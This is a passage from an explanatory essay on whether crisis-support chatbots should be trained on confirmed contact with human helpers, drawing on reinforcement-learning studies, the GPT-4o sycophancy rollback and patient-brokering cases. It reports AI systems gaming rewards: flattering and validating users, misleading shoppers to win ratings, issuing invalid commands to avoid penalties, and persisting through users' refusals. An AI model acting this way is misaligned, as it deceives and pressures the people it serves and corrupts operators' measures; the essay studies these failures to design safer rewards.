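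In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot for mental health counseling, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences between replies. The reward kept rising, but the chatbot's score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. By the end of training, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

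Baldo and colleagues improved this by having another language model read samples during training and write new penalties for habits that the reward seemed to encourage. With the penalties, the benchmark result was 3.84 at the end of training. Training on conversations of several turns didn't prevent the problem by itself. The work comes from Sword Health, a health care company, and didn't measure whether any patient improved. But it shows why an operator needs a measure that isn't used in training, since the reward score alone would have looked like steady progress.

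### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

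OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results. It did not yet have a specific test for sycophancy. The user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing problems with that signal.

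OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Rewarding confirmed contact would avoid that mistake if the operator waited to see what users did. But if the operator used a survey for both the reward and the final check, it could repeat the other mistake.

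### Judging a reply after the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested "hindsight feedback", which means simulating a customer's decision and its result before asking for a rating. When people rate advice at the end of a conversation, they have to guess how it will turn out, so the model can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic. For example, an AI shop assistant can falsely promise an 8K television and get a good rating before the customer discovers the claim was false.

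Researchers trained small Llama models on simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, with a larger Llama model playing the user. Then 200 people, who were each assigned product requirements, tried the shopping chatbots. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their requirements.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
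|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is higher the closer the price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. The first ratings were nearly identical, so an operator that asked users only at the end of the chat couldn't have told which chatbot gave better advice.

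Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even when it contains mistakes, because the chatbot's reply can't influence those mistakes. That argument holds for a television, whose resolution is the same whatever the chatbot says about it. But a referral is supposed to change what the user does, so a simulator would have to predict how each wording affects a frightened person's decision to call. A rewarded model could learn wordings that the simulator wrongly predicts will lead to a call. Real confirmations avoid this problem, though the model can still influence how users report what happened.

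### What to do when no confirmation arrives

For most referrals, the operator will never learn whether the user reached a helper. It can count a missing confirmation as zero, leave the case out, or estimate the answer.

A model can exploit a rule that leaves some cases out of its training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how real users respond. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they originally discarded any example in which the model gave an invalid command. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A chatbot trained only on answered surveys would have the same incentive to keep users who hadn't reached a helper from answering.

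Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Similarly, if an operator scores only the conversations that contain a referral, its chatbot might stop making referrals to people who seem unlikely to call. The operator should score every conversation in which its software detects a crisis, including those where the chatbot referred nobody.

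Giving a referral zero reward when no report comes back removes the incentive to keep failures from being reported. But it also lowers the reward for referrals to any service that can't report back, so an operator should compare rewards only between referrals to the same destination.

Estimating the missing answers can produce good totals for an evaluation. In training, however, the estimating program becomes the reward, as the heart prediction did at Meta, and the chatbot can learn to write replies that the program scores highly.

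A middle course is to recheck a sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) rechecks some of the math answers that a simple program has rejected, estimates how often the program rejects correct ones and adjusts the training signal. Gupta and Joshi put the improvement at 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Similarly, if a clinic confirms 60 of 600 referrals, the chatbot's operator could ask a random 54 of the other 540 users whether they went. If all 54 answer and 6 did go, the clinic has probably missed about 60 contacts in total, so each of its confirmations should count twice as much as one from a service that confirms every contact. The correction fails if the chatbot's wording affects which contacts go unconfirmed.

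### Rewards that arrive weeks later

A user may mention feeling hopeless in nine conversations over three weeks before seeing a therapist. If the chatbot suggested therapy in the first, fourth and eighth conversations, the operator has to decide which of those replies to reward. Rewarding only the last would favor a chatbot that reminds people of appointments they have already made, while rewarding all three equally would teach it that repeating the suggestion works.

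Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which creates another bias, toward faster contact. With a discount of 10% a day, a call the next day is worth 0.90 of the full reward, and a first therapy session after 21 days is worth 0.11. The reward for the call is about eight times as large, even when the person needs regular therapy. An operator can avoid this by giving the full reward for any contact within the time allowed for that destination.

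By the time the reward arrives, the operator may also have replaced the model it applies to. Jackson and colleagues usually get feedback within an hour. They release new Composer versions as often as every five hours, partly because training on an older version's data is harder and increases the risk of overdoing a behavior. An operator that released versions at that pace but waited three weeks for a therapy session would be training on data from about 100 versions earlier. To avoid this, it would have to keep one version in use for weeks, collect the results and then train once.

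There is little evidence that using confirmed contact as a training reward would work. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from individual replies. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons increase manipulation.

### Comparing whole versions instead

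An operator can randomly give users one of two chatbot versions and keep the one that gets more people to a human, without having to work out which replies made the difference. One such comparison also gives a model far less opportunity to exploit mistakes than thousands of individual rewards do.

The operator still has to check whether the version with more confirmed contacts led more users to reach a person or only changed the records. The GPT-4o trial also compared whole versions, and users preferred the one that OpenAI later withdrew.

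Frequently comparing chatbot versions by their confirmed contact rates creates a milder form of the same problem. If an operator tests 20 versions on 1,000 users each, and all of them have a true contact rate of 12%, the highest measured rate will be about 14% by chance alone. Versions that inflate confirmations will also tend to win. The operator should test the winner on new users and check the results against a different source of evidence before release.

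### Using contact as a limit or a test

Developers could set a minimum for confirmed contact instead of training the chatbot to maximize it. For example, a new version might have to get at least as large a share of at-risk users to a human as the current one does. Contacts above the minimum would add no reward, so the model would have no incentive to keep pushing people. It could still inflate the records to reach the minimum.

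Han and colleagues suggest a different constraint, which is to reward hearts only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness. They expect this to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in every message, though they left the idea for future work. The same constraint on referrals would reward contact only if a separate judge agreed that the user's messages called for a referral.

When confirmed contact is used only as a held-out test, the operator trains the model on other things and then checks how many users reached someone. The measure stays reliable only if engineers don't keep adjusting the chatbot until the number rises, because those adjustments would act like a training reward for contact, only more slowly.

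Adding a few reliable confirmations to a reward that can be gamed probably isn't enough to fix it. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment that switched between a faulty checker and a perfect one. Researchers had to use the perfect checker every second step to prevent a collapse, and the model still kept producing the faulty checker's trigger. An operator that can reliably confirm only a few percent of contacts couldn't check nearly that often, so it would do better to keep those cases for testing, including a fresh audit after training.

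### Too many referrals and too much pressure

A reward for confirmed contact would also reward unnecessary referrals, even if the contact records were accurate, and those referrals can crowd out people who need help. In an invented example, a crisis line gets 1,000 calls a day from people who need it and has staff to answer 890. A newly trained chatbot adds 200 callers who only wanted to talk about a bad day. If everyone has the same chance of getting through, about 148 of the new callers reach a counselor, taking the places of 148 people who needed one. The chatbot's operator would still record 148 more successes.

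A chatbot that answers ordinary sadness with a phone number will also teach some users not to mention how they feel, which makes a later crisis harder to detect. A reward can favor such answers. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user said they were unhappy, and the higher-scoring reply dropped the question about what was on their mind and introduced a list of resources.

A chatbot rewarded for confirmed contact loses almost nothing by continuing to ask users who decline. If 5% of refusing users give in each time it asks again, about 40% will have given in after ten more requests. The chatbot is rewarded for all of them and not penalized for the other 60%, who have said no eleven times, some of them for good reasons. The experiments described here didn't train a chatbot on referrals, so they don't show how persistent that training would make it. Nepal and colleagues found that some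 chatbots already persist through ten refusals, and a reward could strengthen that behavior.

Penalizing the model each time a user refuses a referral could teach it never to refer anyone who seems reluctant. A fixed limit is safer. The operator's software, rather than the model, can allow one referral per episode and one question about what is stopping the user, then leave the contact number visible without further prompting. The software should make an exception when the danger clearly increases, and a person should write the rule for that exception.

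### Whether to reward it at all

The best argument for rewarding confirmed contact is that the alternatives, graders' marks and users' approval, are worse targets because neither depends on whether anyone calls. Only results from outside the chat can show that one sentence gets more people to a counselor than another, and training could find the more effective sentences faster than a team of writers. Jackson and colleagues add that real users notice when a model cheats, so each attempt is something like a bug report.

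That last argument is weaker for crisis referrals. A programmer sees that the code doesn't run and complains within the hour, but someone who believes a false claim about a booking may complain much later or never. Confirmations are also few and arrive late, and the chatbot can partly influence them. The people whose answers are easiest to influence may be the ones most at risk. Training on contact would also undermine the operator's best evidence of whether its referrals work.

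For now, confirmed contact is better used to evaluate the chatbot and compare versions than to train it. Rewarding it could become reasonable for a limited set of referrals, such as partner-clinic appointments that users have agreed to include in training. The clinic would record the contact, fixed software would limit the number of referrals, and the operator would check the results against evidence not used in training. The operator should give the reward a small weight at first and stop using it if refusals, missed appointments or unnecessary referrals rise.

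## The bias toward destinations that are easy to confirm

If an operator rewards its chatbot only for confirmed appointments at partner clinics, the chatbot gets no reward for sending someone to their sister. Training will then teach it to favor the clinics, even if every confirmation is accurate and the sister would have helped more. A milder bias arises whenever some destinations report back more often than others.

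The expected reward for any destination is the chance that the user makes contact multiplied by the confirmation rate. The invented example below has no false confirmations.

| Destination | Chance of contact | Confirmation rate | Chance that a contact helps | Expected reward | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner teletherapy | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.285 | 0.12 |
| Free clinic | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
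| Friend | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

A referral to a friend is twice as likely to help as a referral to teletherapy, but the teletherapy referral receives almost five times the reward. Ranking the destinations by reward exactly reverses their ranking by benefit.

Suppose the chatbot refers 1,200 similar users and at first divides them equally among the three destinations. After training, it sends 1,000 to teletherapy and 100 to each of the others.

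| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed contacts | 178 | 301 |
| Actual contacts | 520 | 400 |
| People helped | 224 | 164 |

The operator sees confirmed contacts rise by 69%, while 120 fewer people reach anyone and 60 fewer get help. An auditor who checked the 301 confirmations would find that all were real. The chatbot hasn't misled anyone about what counts as contact, so the safeguards against false confirmations wouldn't catch the problem.

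For chatbots, this bias is so far an inference from how reinforcement learning works, and researchers haven't documented it in a deployed assistant. The experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Han and colleagues couldn't have revealed it, because they rewarded approval and heart emojis instead of confirmed referrals. The evidence for expecting it comes from economics, medical statistics and a scandal in American addiction treatment.

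### Who loses

A woman who needs to leave her husband may be better off with a shelter than with an online therapist. But if the shelter can't legally confirm a client's name, recommending it earns the chatbot no credit. A mutual-aid group that keeps no attendance list and a two-person clinic with a paper calendar have the same disadvantage. Relatives and friends rarely tell anyone that a user contacted them, although in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, suggestions to contact them were the ones associated with reported contact.

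In a county where no service is connected to the operator's system, almost nothing the chatbot recommends can earn a reward, so it learns little in training about what works there and will tend to repeat what worked elsewhere. For example, it might recommend a teletherapy company to someone whose internet connection can't carry a video call.

If services that report back tend to be better, rewarding confirmed contact will sometimes steer people to better services. For example, a clinic that tracks its appointments well enough to report them may also notice when a patient misses one and phone them. But an operator can't assume this, because having reporting software is weak evidence that a service suits a particular person.

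### Paying for the task that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the same problem in employment, where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

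Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students. Their model predicts a loss even from a teacher who never cheats but spends more of the day on tested skills.

In the model, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The fraction C₁₂ / C₂₂ comes from the worker's cost function and is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour of drilling is worth 1, an hour of discussion is worth 3, and each extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour of discussion. The net value of an extra hour of drilling is then 1 − (3 × 0.5) = −0.5, so a bonus for test scores does more harm than good.

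When a chatbot recommends one destination at a time, each recommendation takes the place of another. In the example above, moving one referral from a friend to teletherapy adds teletherapy's expected benefit of 0.12 but loses the friend's 0.24.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result, that a fixed wage is the best contract for a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that work done without any such care is worthless, and that the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all his effort into speed and the job is worth nothing. With a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his effort, so he can follow the homeowner's instructions.

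A chatbot without a contact reward resembles the contractor on a fixed wage, because its other training already leads it to make referrals. The comparison is imperfect, since a language model doesn't get tired and instead has to divide up the user's attention and willingness to try something. The proof also assumes that the unmeasured part is essential. If only a few users needed a friend or a shelter, a small reward for confirmed contact could still do more good than harm.

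### When only some cases get checked

Doctors evaluating a new diagnostic test have a similar problem with missing information, called verification bias. They want to compare the test with a more reliable one, such as a biopsy, but biopsies are unpleasant and expensive, so doctors mostly perform them on people who test positive on the new one.

In an invented study of 1,000 patients, 200 test positive and 800 test negative. The doctors biopsy all 200 positives and find that 160 have the disease. They biopsy only 80 of the negatives and find 8 more cases. If they count only the patients who had biopsies, the test seems to have caught 160 of 168 cases, or 95%.

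In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that estimates how many unchecked patients have the disease from the checked patients with the same test result. Since 10% of the checked patients who tested negative had the disease, about 80 of all 800 who tested negative probably did. The new test therefore caught 160 of about 240 cases, or 67%.

The correction works only if the test result alone determines who gets a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the results can still be biased if doctors also used other information about the patient. For example, a doctor might biopsy the patients who tested negative but looked ill, and the 10% would then be too high for the other patients who tested negative.

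For a chatbot, the destination corresponds to the test result, because it affects how likely the operator is to learn what happened. An operator could follow up a random sample of referrals to each destination and use the results to estimate how many of the other users made contact. If it followed up only friends who had agreed to answer questions, it could overestimate contact, since a friend who replies may also be more likely to have picked up the phone. An operator that counts every missing confirmation as a failure makes a larger error than the doctors did, because the doctors left out the patients they hadn't checked.

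### What paid referrers did in addiction treatment

Patient brokers send patients to American addiction treatment centers for pay. Their pay usually depended on a confirmed event, the patient's admission, so their behavior shows what human referrers may do under that kind of reward.

The closest parallel is a telephone helpline. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Examining Advertising and Marketing Practices within the Substance Use Treatment Industry* (2018), a staff memo for a hearing, describes helplines run by companies that also owned treatment centers. Some paid staff a bonus for each caller who enrolled in the company's own facility. Other call centers sold calls to treatment centers, in some cases for $20 to $40 each, and some connected callers without first asking what they needed. A caller might have been better off with a methadone clinic near home, but the person answering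 the phone had no financial reason to suggest one.

Larger payments led to worse behavior. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced to 15 Months in Prison* describes a case in which treatment centers typically paid a marketing company $5,000 to $10,000 per patient. The company's recruiters looked for drug users with good private insurance and offered them bribes, often several thousand dollars, to enter treatment. A recruiter in New Jersey kept in touch with his patients and told them to stay long enough to trigger the payment. In other California cases, the department alleged that facility owners assigned each patient a value based on their type of insurance.

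The problem was widespread enough in southeastern Florida for a state attorney to set up a task force. Denigan-Macauley (2019) reported in *Substance Use Disorder*, her Senate testimony for the audit office GAO, that treatment providers there paid recovery home operators $300 to $500 or more a week for each person they referred. By December 2017, police had charged more than 40 people, mostly with patient brokering, and courts had convicted at least 13. Utah officials had received allegations that providers encouraged people to use drugs before admission so that their insurance would cover more intensive treatment.

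*Patient brokering in for-profit substance use disorder treatment* (Clingan, D’Ambrosio and Davidson, 2023) reports similar accounts from Southern California, drawn from interviews with 20 people with opioid addiction and 20 professionals. Fifteen of the patients and 12 of the professionals described financial or material inducements to enter treatment. Of the 10 patients who had come from other states, seven said a broker or treatment center had paid for or booked their flight. One woman said a broker had offered her $4,000 to attend for 20 days. Clingan and colleagues recruited through flyers, professional contacts and referrals from other participants, so these shares don't show how common brokering was.

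These cases are evidence of what payments can encourage, but prosecutors and congressional committees concentrate on the worst ones. The brokers also knew what they were doing and earned large sums, whereas a chatbot can gradually come to refer more users to its operator's partners without anyone choosing that result. The cases are still relevant to chatbots because accurate records didn't prevent the harm. The patients did enter treatment, and the centers had good reason to confirm this before paying.

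### The 2018 law against paying for referrals

In October 2018, Congress made such payments a federal crime. Section 220 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2023) applies to referrals to recovery homes, addiction treatment facilities and laboratories when a health plan covers the services. Anyone who knowingly and willfully pays or accepts something of value for such a referral can face a fine of up to $200,000, up to 10 years in prison, or both, for each occurrence.

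The law exempts pay to employees and genuine contractors if the pay doesn't depend on how many people they refer, how many tests those people have, or how much the insurer is billed. A treatment center can therefore pay its helpline staff a fixed salary, which also follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A salary removes the pressure to admit every caller, but staff will probably still favor their employer's own facility.

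A contract for fixed payments can also hide variable ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Addiction Treatment Facility Operator Convicted* reports that a jury found Casey Mahoney had paid brokers nearly $2.9 million in illegal kickbacks. His contracts with the brokers specified fixed payments, but he and the brokers negotiated the amounts based on patients' insurance reimbursements and the number of days he could bill. According to the IRS, Mahoney also had employees send brokers to find former patients with lucrative insurance, whom he called his "most wanted list".

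A chatbot operator could make the same mistake without breaking any law, by leaving confirmed contact out of the training reward but then releasing whichever version sends the most bookings to its partners. An auditor who wants to know what the chatbot is being pushed to do should ask what the reward contains, how the operator chooses between versions, and whether partners pay the operator for clients.

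Clingan and colleagues interviewed patients between November 2018 and May 2019 about treatment as far back as 2012, so the study can't show whether the law reduced brokering.

### Dividing by the confirmation rate

One way to correct the reward is to give more weight to confirmations from destinations that rarely send them. If only a quarter of contacts at the free clinic produce a confirmation, each confirmation counts as four. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

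Let *p* be the chance of contact and *c* the confirmation rate. A confirmation arrives with probability *p* × *c* and earns a reward of 1/*c*, so the expected reward is *p*, the actual chance of contact. The variance, which measures how much the reward varies from one referral to the next, is *p*/*c* − *p*².

| Destination | Reward per confirmation | Expected reward | Variance per referral | Referrals needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
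|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner teletherapy | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 | about 90 |
| Free clinic | 4 | 0.40 | 1.44 | about 580 |
| Friend | 10 | 0.60 | 5.64 | about 2,260 |

The correction restores the right order, but it makes the reward for referrals to friends very noisy. Of 100 such referrals, 60 lead to contact, but only about six receive a reward of 10 and the rest receive nothing. Training will strongly reinforce whatever the chatbot happened to write in those six conversations. The operator needs about 25 times as many referrals to learn as much about friends as about teletherapy.

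Operators could limit the noise by capping the weights. With a cap of 4, the variance for friends falls from 5.64 to 0.90. But the expected reward for friends also falls, from 0.60 to 0.24, which puts friends below teletherapy again.

For math problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compares a correction that makes the reward right on average with one that adjusts the weight of each training step. The second was more stable under heavy noise, and it requires only the share of correct answers that the checker misses. For referrals, the operator would still have to know the share of successful contacts that the check misses at each destination.

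A wrong estimate of the confirmation rate can reverse the ranking. If the operator thinks 20% of contacts with friends produce a confirmation, when only 10% do, it will make each confirmation worth 5 instead of 10. The expected reward for friends will then be 0.30, the same as for teletherapy and less than the free clinic's 0.40. If it thinks the rate is 5%, the expected reward will be 1.20, which is at least obviously wrong, because a chance of contact can't exceed 1.

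The model may also be able to change the confirmation rate. Suppose it learns to end every referral to a friend with "Come back and tell me how it went," and the rate rises from 10% to 30%. If the operator keeps using a weight of 10, the expected reward triples to 1.80 even though no more users contact a friend. Updating the estimate of the rate fixes this until the model finds another way to encourage reports.

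False confirmations grow in the same proportion. If 2% of users who didn't talk to a friend say they did, the expected reward for friends rises by 0.08. The same error rate at the teletherapy company would add only about 0.015.

A shelter that never confirms anyone scores zero no matter what weight the operator applies. Weighting is therefore most useful between destinations with fairly similar confirmation rates, such as two clinics that confirm 95% and 70% of contacts.

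### Judging whether the recommendation fits

An operator could reward the chatbot for recommending a suitable destination, without waiting to see whether the user got there. A clinician, or a model that clinicians have checked, would judge suitability from the conversation. For example, someone who mentions a violent partner should hear about a domestic-violence service, and someone who can't pay should not get a list of private therapists. This method can assess a referral to a shelter as easily as one to a teletherapy company, because it doesn't need a report from either.

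The judge shouldn't know which services are the operator's partners. It also needs enough information about the user, but a short message such as "I can't do this anymore" may not show whether they have family nearby. In that case, the judge should give the chatbot credit for asking a useful question before it recommends anyone.

This approach rewards a prediction about what will help, which may be wrong. If judges rate professional care as safer than talking to a friend, the chatbot will learn that preference, and the reward won't measure whether users go. The model can also learn to write what the judge scores highly, as models have with other automated judges. But the judge's errors don't depend on which services have compatible software, so its prediction is a better basis for choosing the destination than confirmed contact.

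### Comparing referrals only within one type

Confirmed contact can still help improve how a chatbot makes a referral once it has chosen the destination. The operator can compare referrals to friends only with one another by subtracting the average reward for that destination type from each conversation's reward.

For example, referrals to friends earn an average reward of 0.06. If one wording earns 0.08 and another earns 0.04, subtracting that average gives adjusted rewards of +0.02 and −0.02. The average adjusted reward is zero for friends, free clinics and teletherapy, so the chatbot gains nothing on average by switching from one to another.

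The chatbot may still have a reason to sort users by how likely they are to keep appointments. Someone who rarely keeps them would lower the teletherapy results, where a failure scores 0.285 below the average. A failure with a friend scores only 0.06 below, because the operator rarely expects a confirmation there. The chatbot could therefore learn to send users who seem unlikely to keep an appointment, including those who most need a therapist, to their friends instead.

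Separating the two decisions would prevent this. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with stronger incentives, and the other tasks to another. An operator could have one model choose the destination and a second model help the user get there. The first would be rewarded for how well the destination fits, and the second for confirmed contact. The second model could change the destination only if the user asked.

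The types also have to be narrow. If "therapist" is a single type, a partner company will still have an advantage over a therapist in the user's town who doesn't report back. The chatbot will also improve faster where confirmations are common. A wording that gets 10 more users in 100 to make contact produces 9.5 extra confirmations at the teletherapy company, but only one when the contact is with a friend.

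### Watching the mix of destinations

An operator should check whether training changes where the chatbot sends people, whatever reward the training uses. Clinicians can write a fixed set of test conversations, and the operator can run them through the chatbot before and after training and record which destination each version recommends first. This test requires no information about real users, and it covers referrals to shelters and friends as fully as referrals to partner clinics.

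With 1,200 conversations, if a destination starts with a third of the referrals, the standard error of the change in its share is at most about 2 percentage points, so a drop from 33% to 25% would be hard to explain by chance. Comparing real conversations from two months is less reliable because the users may have changed. For example, a new partnership with a university would bring in students who need different services.

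Overall referral rates can hide changes that cancel out. If the chatbot recommends shelters less often to people who describe violence and more often to people who have lost their homes, the overall share of shelter referrals might stay the same. The operator should check referrals separately for people who mention violence, have no insurance or live far from a connected service.

Outside researchers could run a similar test. Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots by giving them the same scripted refusals. A comparable set of conversations could show whether referrals had moved toward an operator's partners. A shift wouldn't prove that the reward caused it, since a commercial agreement or a change in the chatbot's instructions could have the same effect.

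A change in the mix of destinations isn't necessarily bad. The earlier version may have referred too many people to a friend when they needed a doctor. To find out, clinicians can read the conversations in which the two versions recommended different destinations, without knowing which version made which recommendation. If they usually prefer the older version's recommendations, the operator shouldn't release the new version, even if it can confirm many more contacts.

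## Finding out whether the contact helped

Even with a perfect record of contacts, an operator can't know whether anyone was better off afterwards. For example, a mother might phone a charity about her electricity bill and talk to a worker for ten minutes, but the charity has spent its money for the month and the power company cuts her off. Services that help people with bills, housing and therapy have often measured contact and benefit separately, and the two measures can differ widely.

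### Callers who reached an agency and got nothing

2-1-1 is an American helpline that refers callers to local social services. In *Getting Help from 2-1-1* (2016), Boyum, Kreuter and colleagues followed a random sample of 1,235 callers in Missouri and asked them a month later what had come of their referrals.

| What callers reported after one month | Share |
|---|---|
| Remembered a referral | 93% |
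| Tried to contact at least one | 91% |
| Reached at least one | 82% |
| Received assistance from it | 36% |

Fewer than half of the people who reached an agency received assistance, according to the Brown School's *Study shows gaps in system for addressing social needs* (2016). The share ranged from 17% for housing to 67% for food. The most common reason people received nothing was that the agency lacked funding, which a better referral could hardly have fixed.

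Callers who got assistance had about three times the odds of saying their problem had been resolved, though the difference was smaller for people with several unmet needs. Some of the difference may be because callers with easier problems were more likely to get assistance. For example, a caller who is $50 short is easier to help than one who owes six months' rent.

Less careful follow-up can make a helpline look better. In the *Follow up and Quality Assurance Report 2023*, a helpline reports that 65.5% of callers who followed through on a referral received help. It had 19,119 calls suitable for a follow-up survey about callers' needs but got data from only 380 callers, or 2%. Portland State University (2020) had more success with the 211info family service, where 56% of callers who agreed to an interview completed one. But many others were never asked, often because they wanted to get off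 the phone once they had their referral.

### A navigator compared with a list

In 2017 the US government began an experiment called Accountable Health Communities. Participating organizations screened more than a million people on Medicare or Medicaid (public insurance for older people and people on low incomes) for problems with housing, food, transport, utilities and violence. People with at least one of these problems and two or more emergency-room visits in the past year could get a navigator, who helped them contact services and followed up for as long as a year.

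In the *Accountable Health Communities (AHC) Model Evaluation Third Evaluation Report*, Beil, Bevc and colleagues (2024) found that 79% of eligible people accepted a navigator. Of those who received navigation, 40% had at least one need resolved, 11% connected with a service but had no need resolved, and 49% had neither result on record. Navigators lost touch with about 30%, so some of that last group may have solved their problems without telling anyone.

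Results from a control group suggest that the navigators were not responsible for the 40%. Part of the program randomly assigned people to receive either a list of services or the same list plus the offer of a navigator. In a survey about six months later, between 50% and 55% of each group had used community services, and 30% of each group had resolved all their original needs. The offer of a navigator made no detectable difference to either result.

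The survey had weaknesses. It covered any community services used in the past six months, including ones people had found for themselves, and it ran from January 2020 to January 2022, when the pandemic was disrupting services. Still, its results do not support the claim that the program produced "moderate increases" in connections and resolved needs, which appears in *Accountable Health Communities Model*, a short summary from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

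### A waiting-time target that counts the first appointment

NHS Talking Therapies in England has a target that at least 75% of patients who finish a course of treatment should have waited no more than six weeks for their first treatment appointment. In June 2026 the figure was 85.2%, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors* (2026).

However, the BBC's *Hidden waits 'leave mental health patients in limbo'* explained that for most patients the first session combined an assessment with basic advice, and the main treatment began at the second. In 2018–19 the service met its target easily, but half of the patients who had a second session waited more than 28 days for it, and one in six waited more than 90. By 2021–22 the share waiting more than 90 days had fallen to 12.9%, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. PoliticsHome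 reported that the average wait that year was 21 days for the first session and another 50 for the second.

Some experts and family doctors blamed the target, telling Pulse, a magazine for doctors, that it led local health bodies to rush first appointments but gave them no incentive to provide the next one promptly. Pulse also found that 42% of patients who started treatment completed only one session. But referrals had risen by more than 10% in a year and therapists were in short supply, so patients might have faced long waits even without the target.

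In 2024 an official question asked how long patients waited for regular talking therapy to begin. Caulfield (2024), in *Mental Health Services*, answered for the government with the average wait for a first treatment, 19.8 days. Newer national figures for the wait after that first treatment are hard to find, because NHS England warned readers in its August 2026 release not to use its measure of days between treatments. Local figures suggest that patients still face long waits after their first appointment. In City & Hackney Talking Therapies' *Waiting Times October 2025* (2025), the longest wait for a standard assessment was five weeks, but patients moving from assessment to more intensive therapy waited up to 21 weeks.

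The recovery figures also depend on whom the NHS counts. According to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25*, 1.21 million referrals led to a first appointment that year, 670,419 completed a course, and 50.5% of completed courses ended in recovery. A parliamentary answer on Streetguide defines a completed course as at least two attended appointments, so the 50.5% leaves out everyone who came once. The three figures don't follow the same patients, but together they imply at most 28 recoveries for every 100 first appointments. Some people who came once may have got all the help they wanted.

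### Where contact is a fair substitute

Contact is better evidence of benefit when the service has enough of what people came for, or when the conversation is itself the help. *Improving community participation in clinical and translational research* describes a project where community health workers referred people to medical and social services. People had obtained only 386 of 2,174 social services (17.8%) within 30 days, but they rated 91.2% of those as helpful. In a project like this, an operator could count the services obtained instead of the helpful ones and get nearly the same answer. However, obtaining a service is a stricter test than talking to someone there.

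A breastfeeding helpline gives most of its help during the call, so contact would be a reasonable stand-in for having been helped. *Callers’ attitudes and experiences of UK breastfeeding helpline support* reports that 75% of callers thought the support had helped them resolve their issue, so the stand-in would be wrong for about one in four. *UK Breastfeeding Helpline support*, which appears to use the same survey, reports that 94% of 908 callers were satisfied or very satisfied. Satisfaction would be a poorer measure, because a mother can like the volunteer and still be in pain.

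Evidence of this kind is weaker for people in crisis. In *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men*, a study of a British domestic-violence helpline, all 711 callers who answered the question called their conversation useful, so the answers can't separate good calls from poor ones. People in the ResourceBot study who had called a crisis line, however, gave it very low ratings. Research has linked the launch of 988 to fewer youth suicide deaths than projected, but it compares population totals and doesn't follow individual callers, so it doesn't settle whether the calls helped.

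An operator could ask a small group of consenting users who contacted each service whether the contact helped. If nine out of ten say yes for a food pantry and two out of ten for a housing office, the operator can treat contact as a sign that the user was helped at the pantry, but not at the housing office. It should ask again when a service loses funding or its waiting list grows.

### Contacts that do harm

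A crisis counselor who believes a caller is about to die may send the police to find them. That can save the caller's life, but it can also lead to officers at the door in front of the neighbors, a forced trip to hospital or a violent confrontation. A log of contacts would count each case as a success, because a counselor answered and they talked.

Koko says hotlines rarely call the police, but even a 0.5% rate would mean police calls for 50 people in 10,000 contacts. Harm to those people would matter even though it would barely change the average outcome. Some of the harm may appear only later, when a person refuses the next referral.

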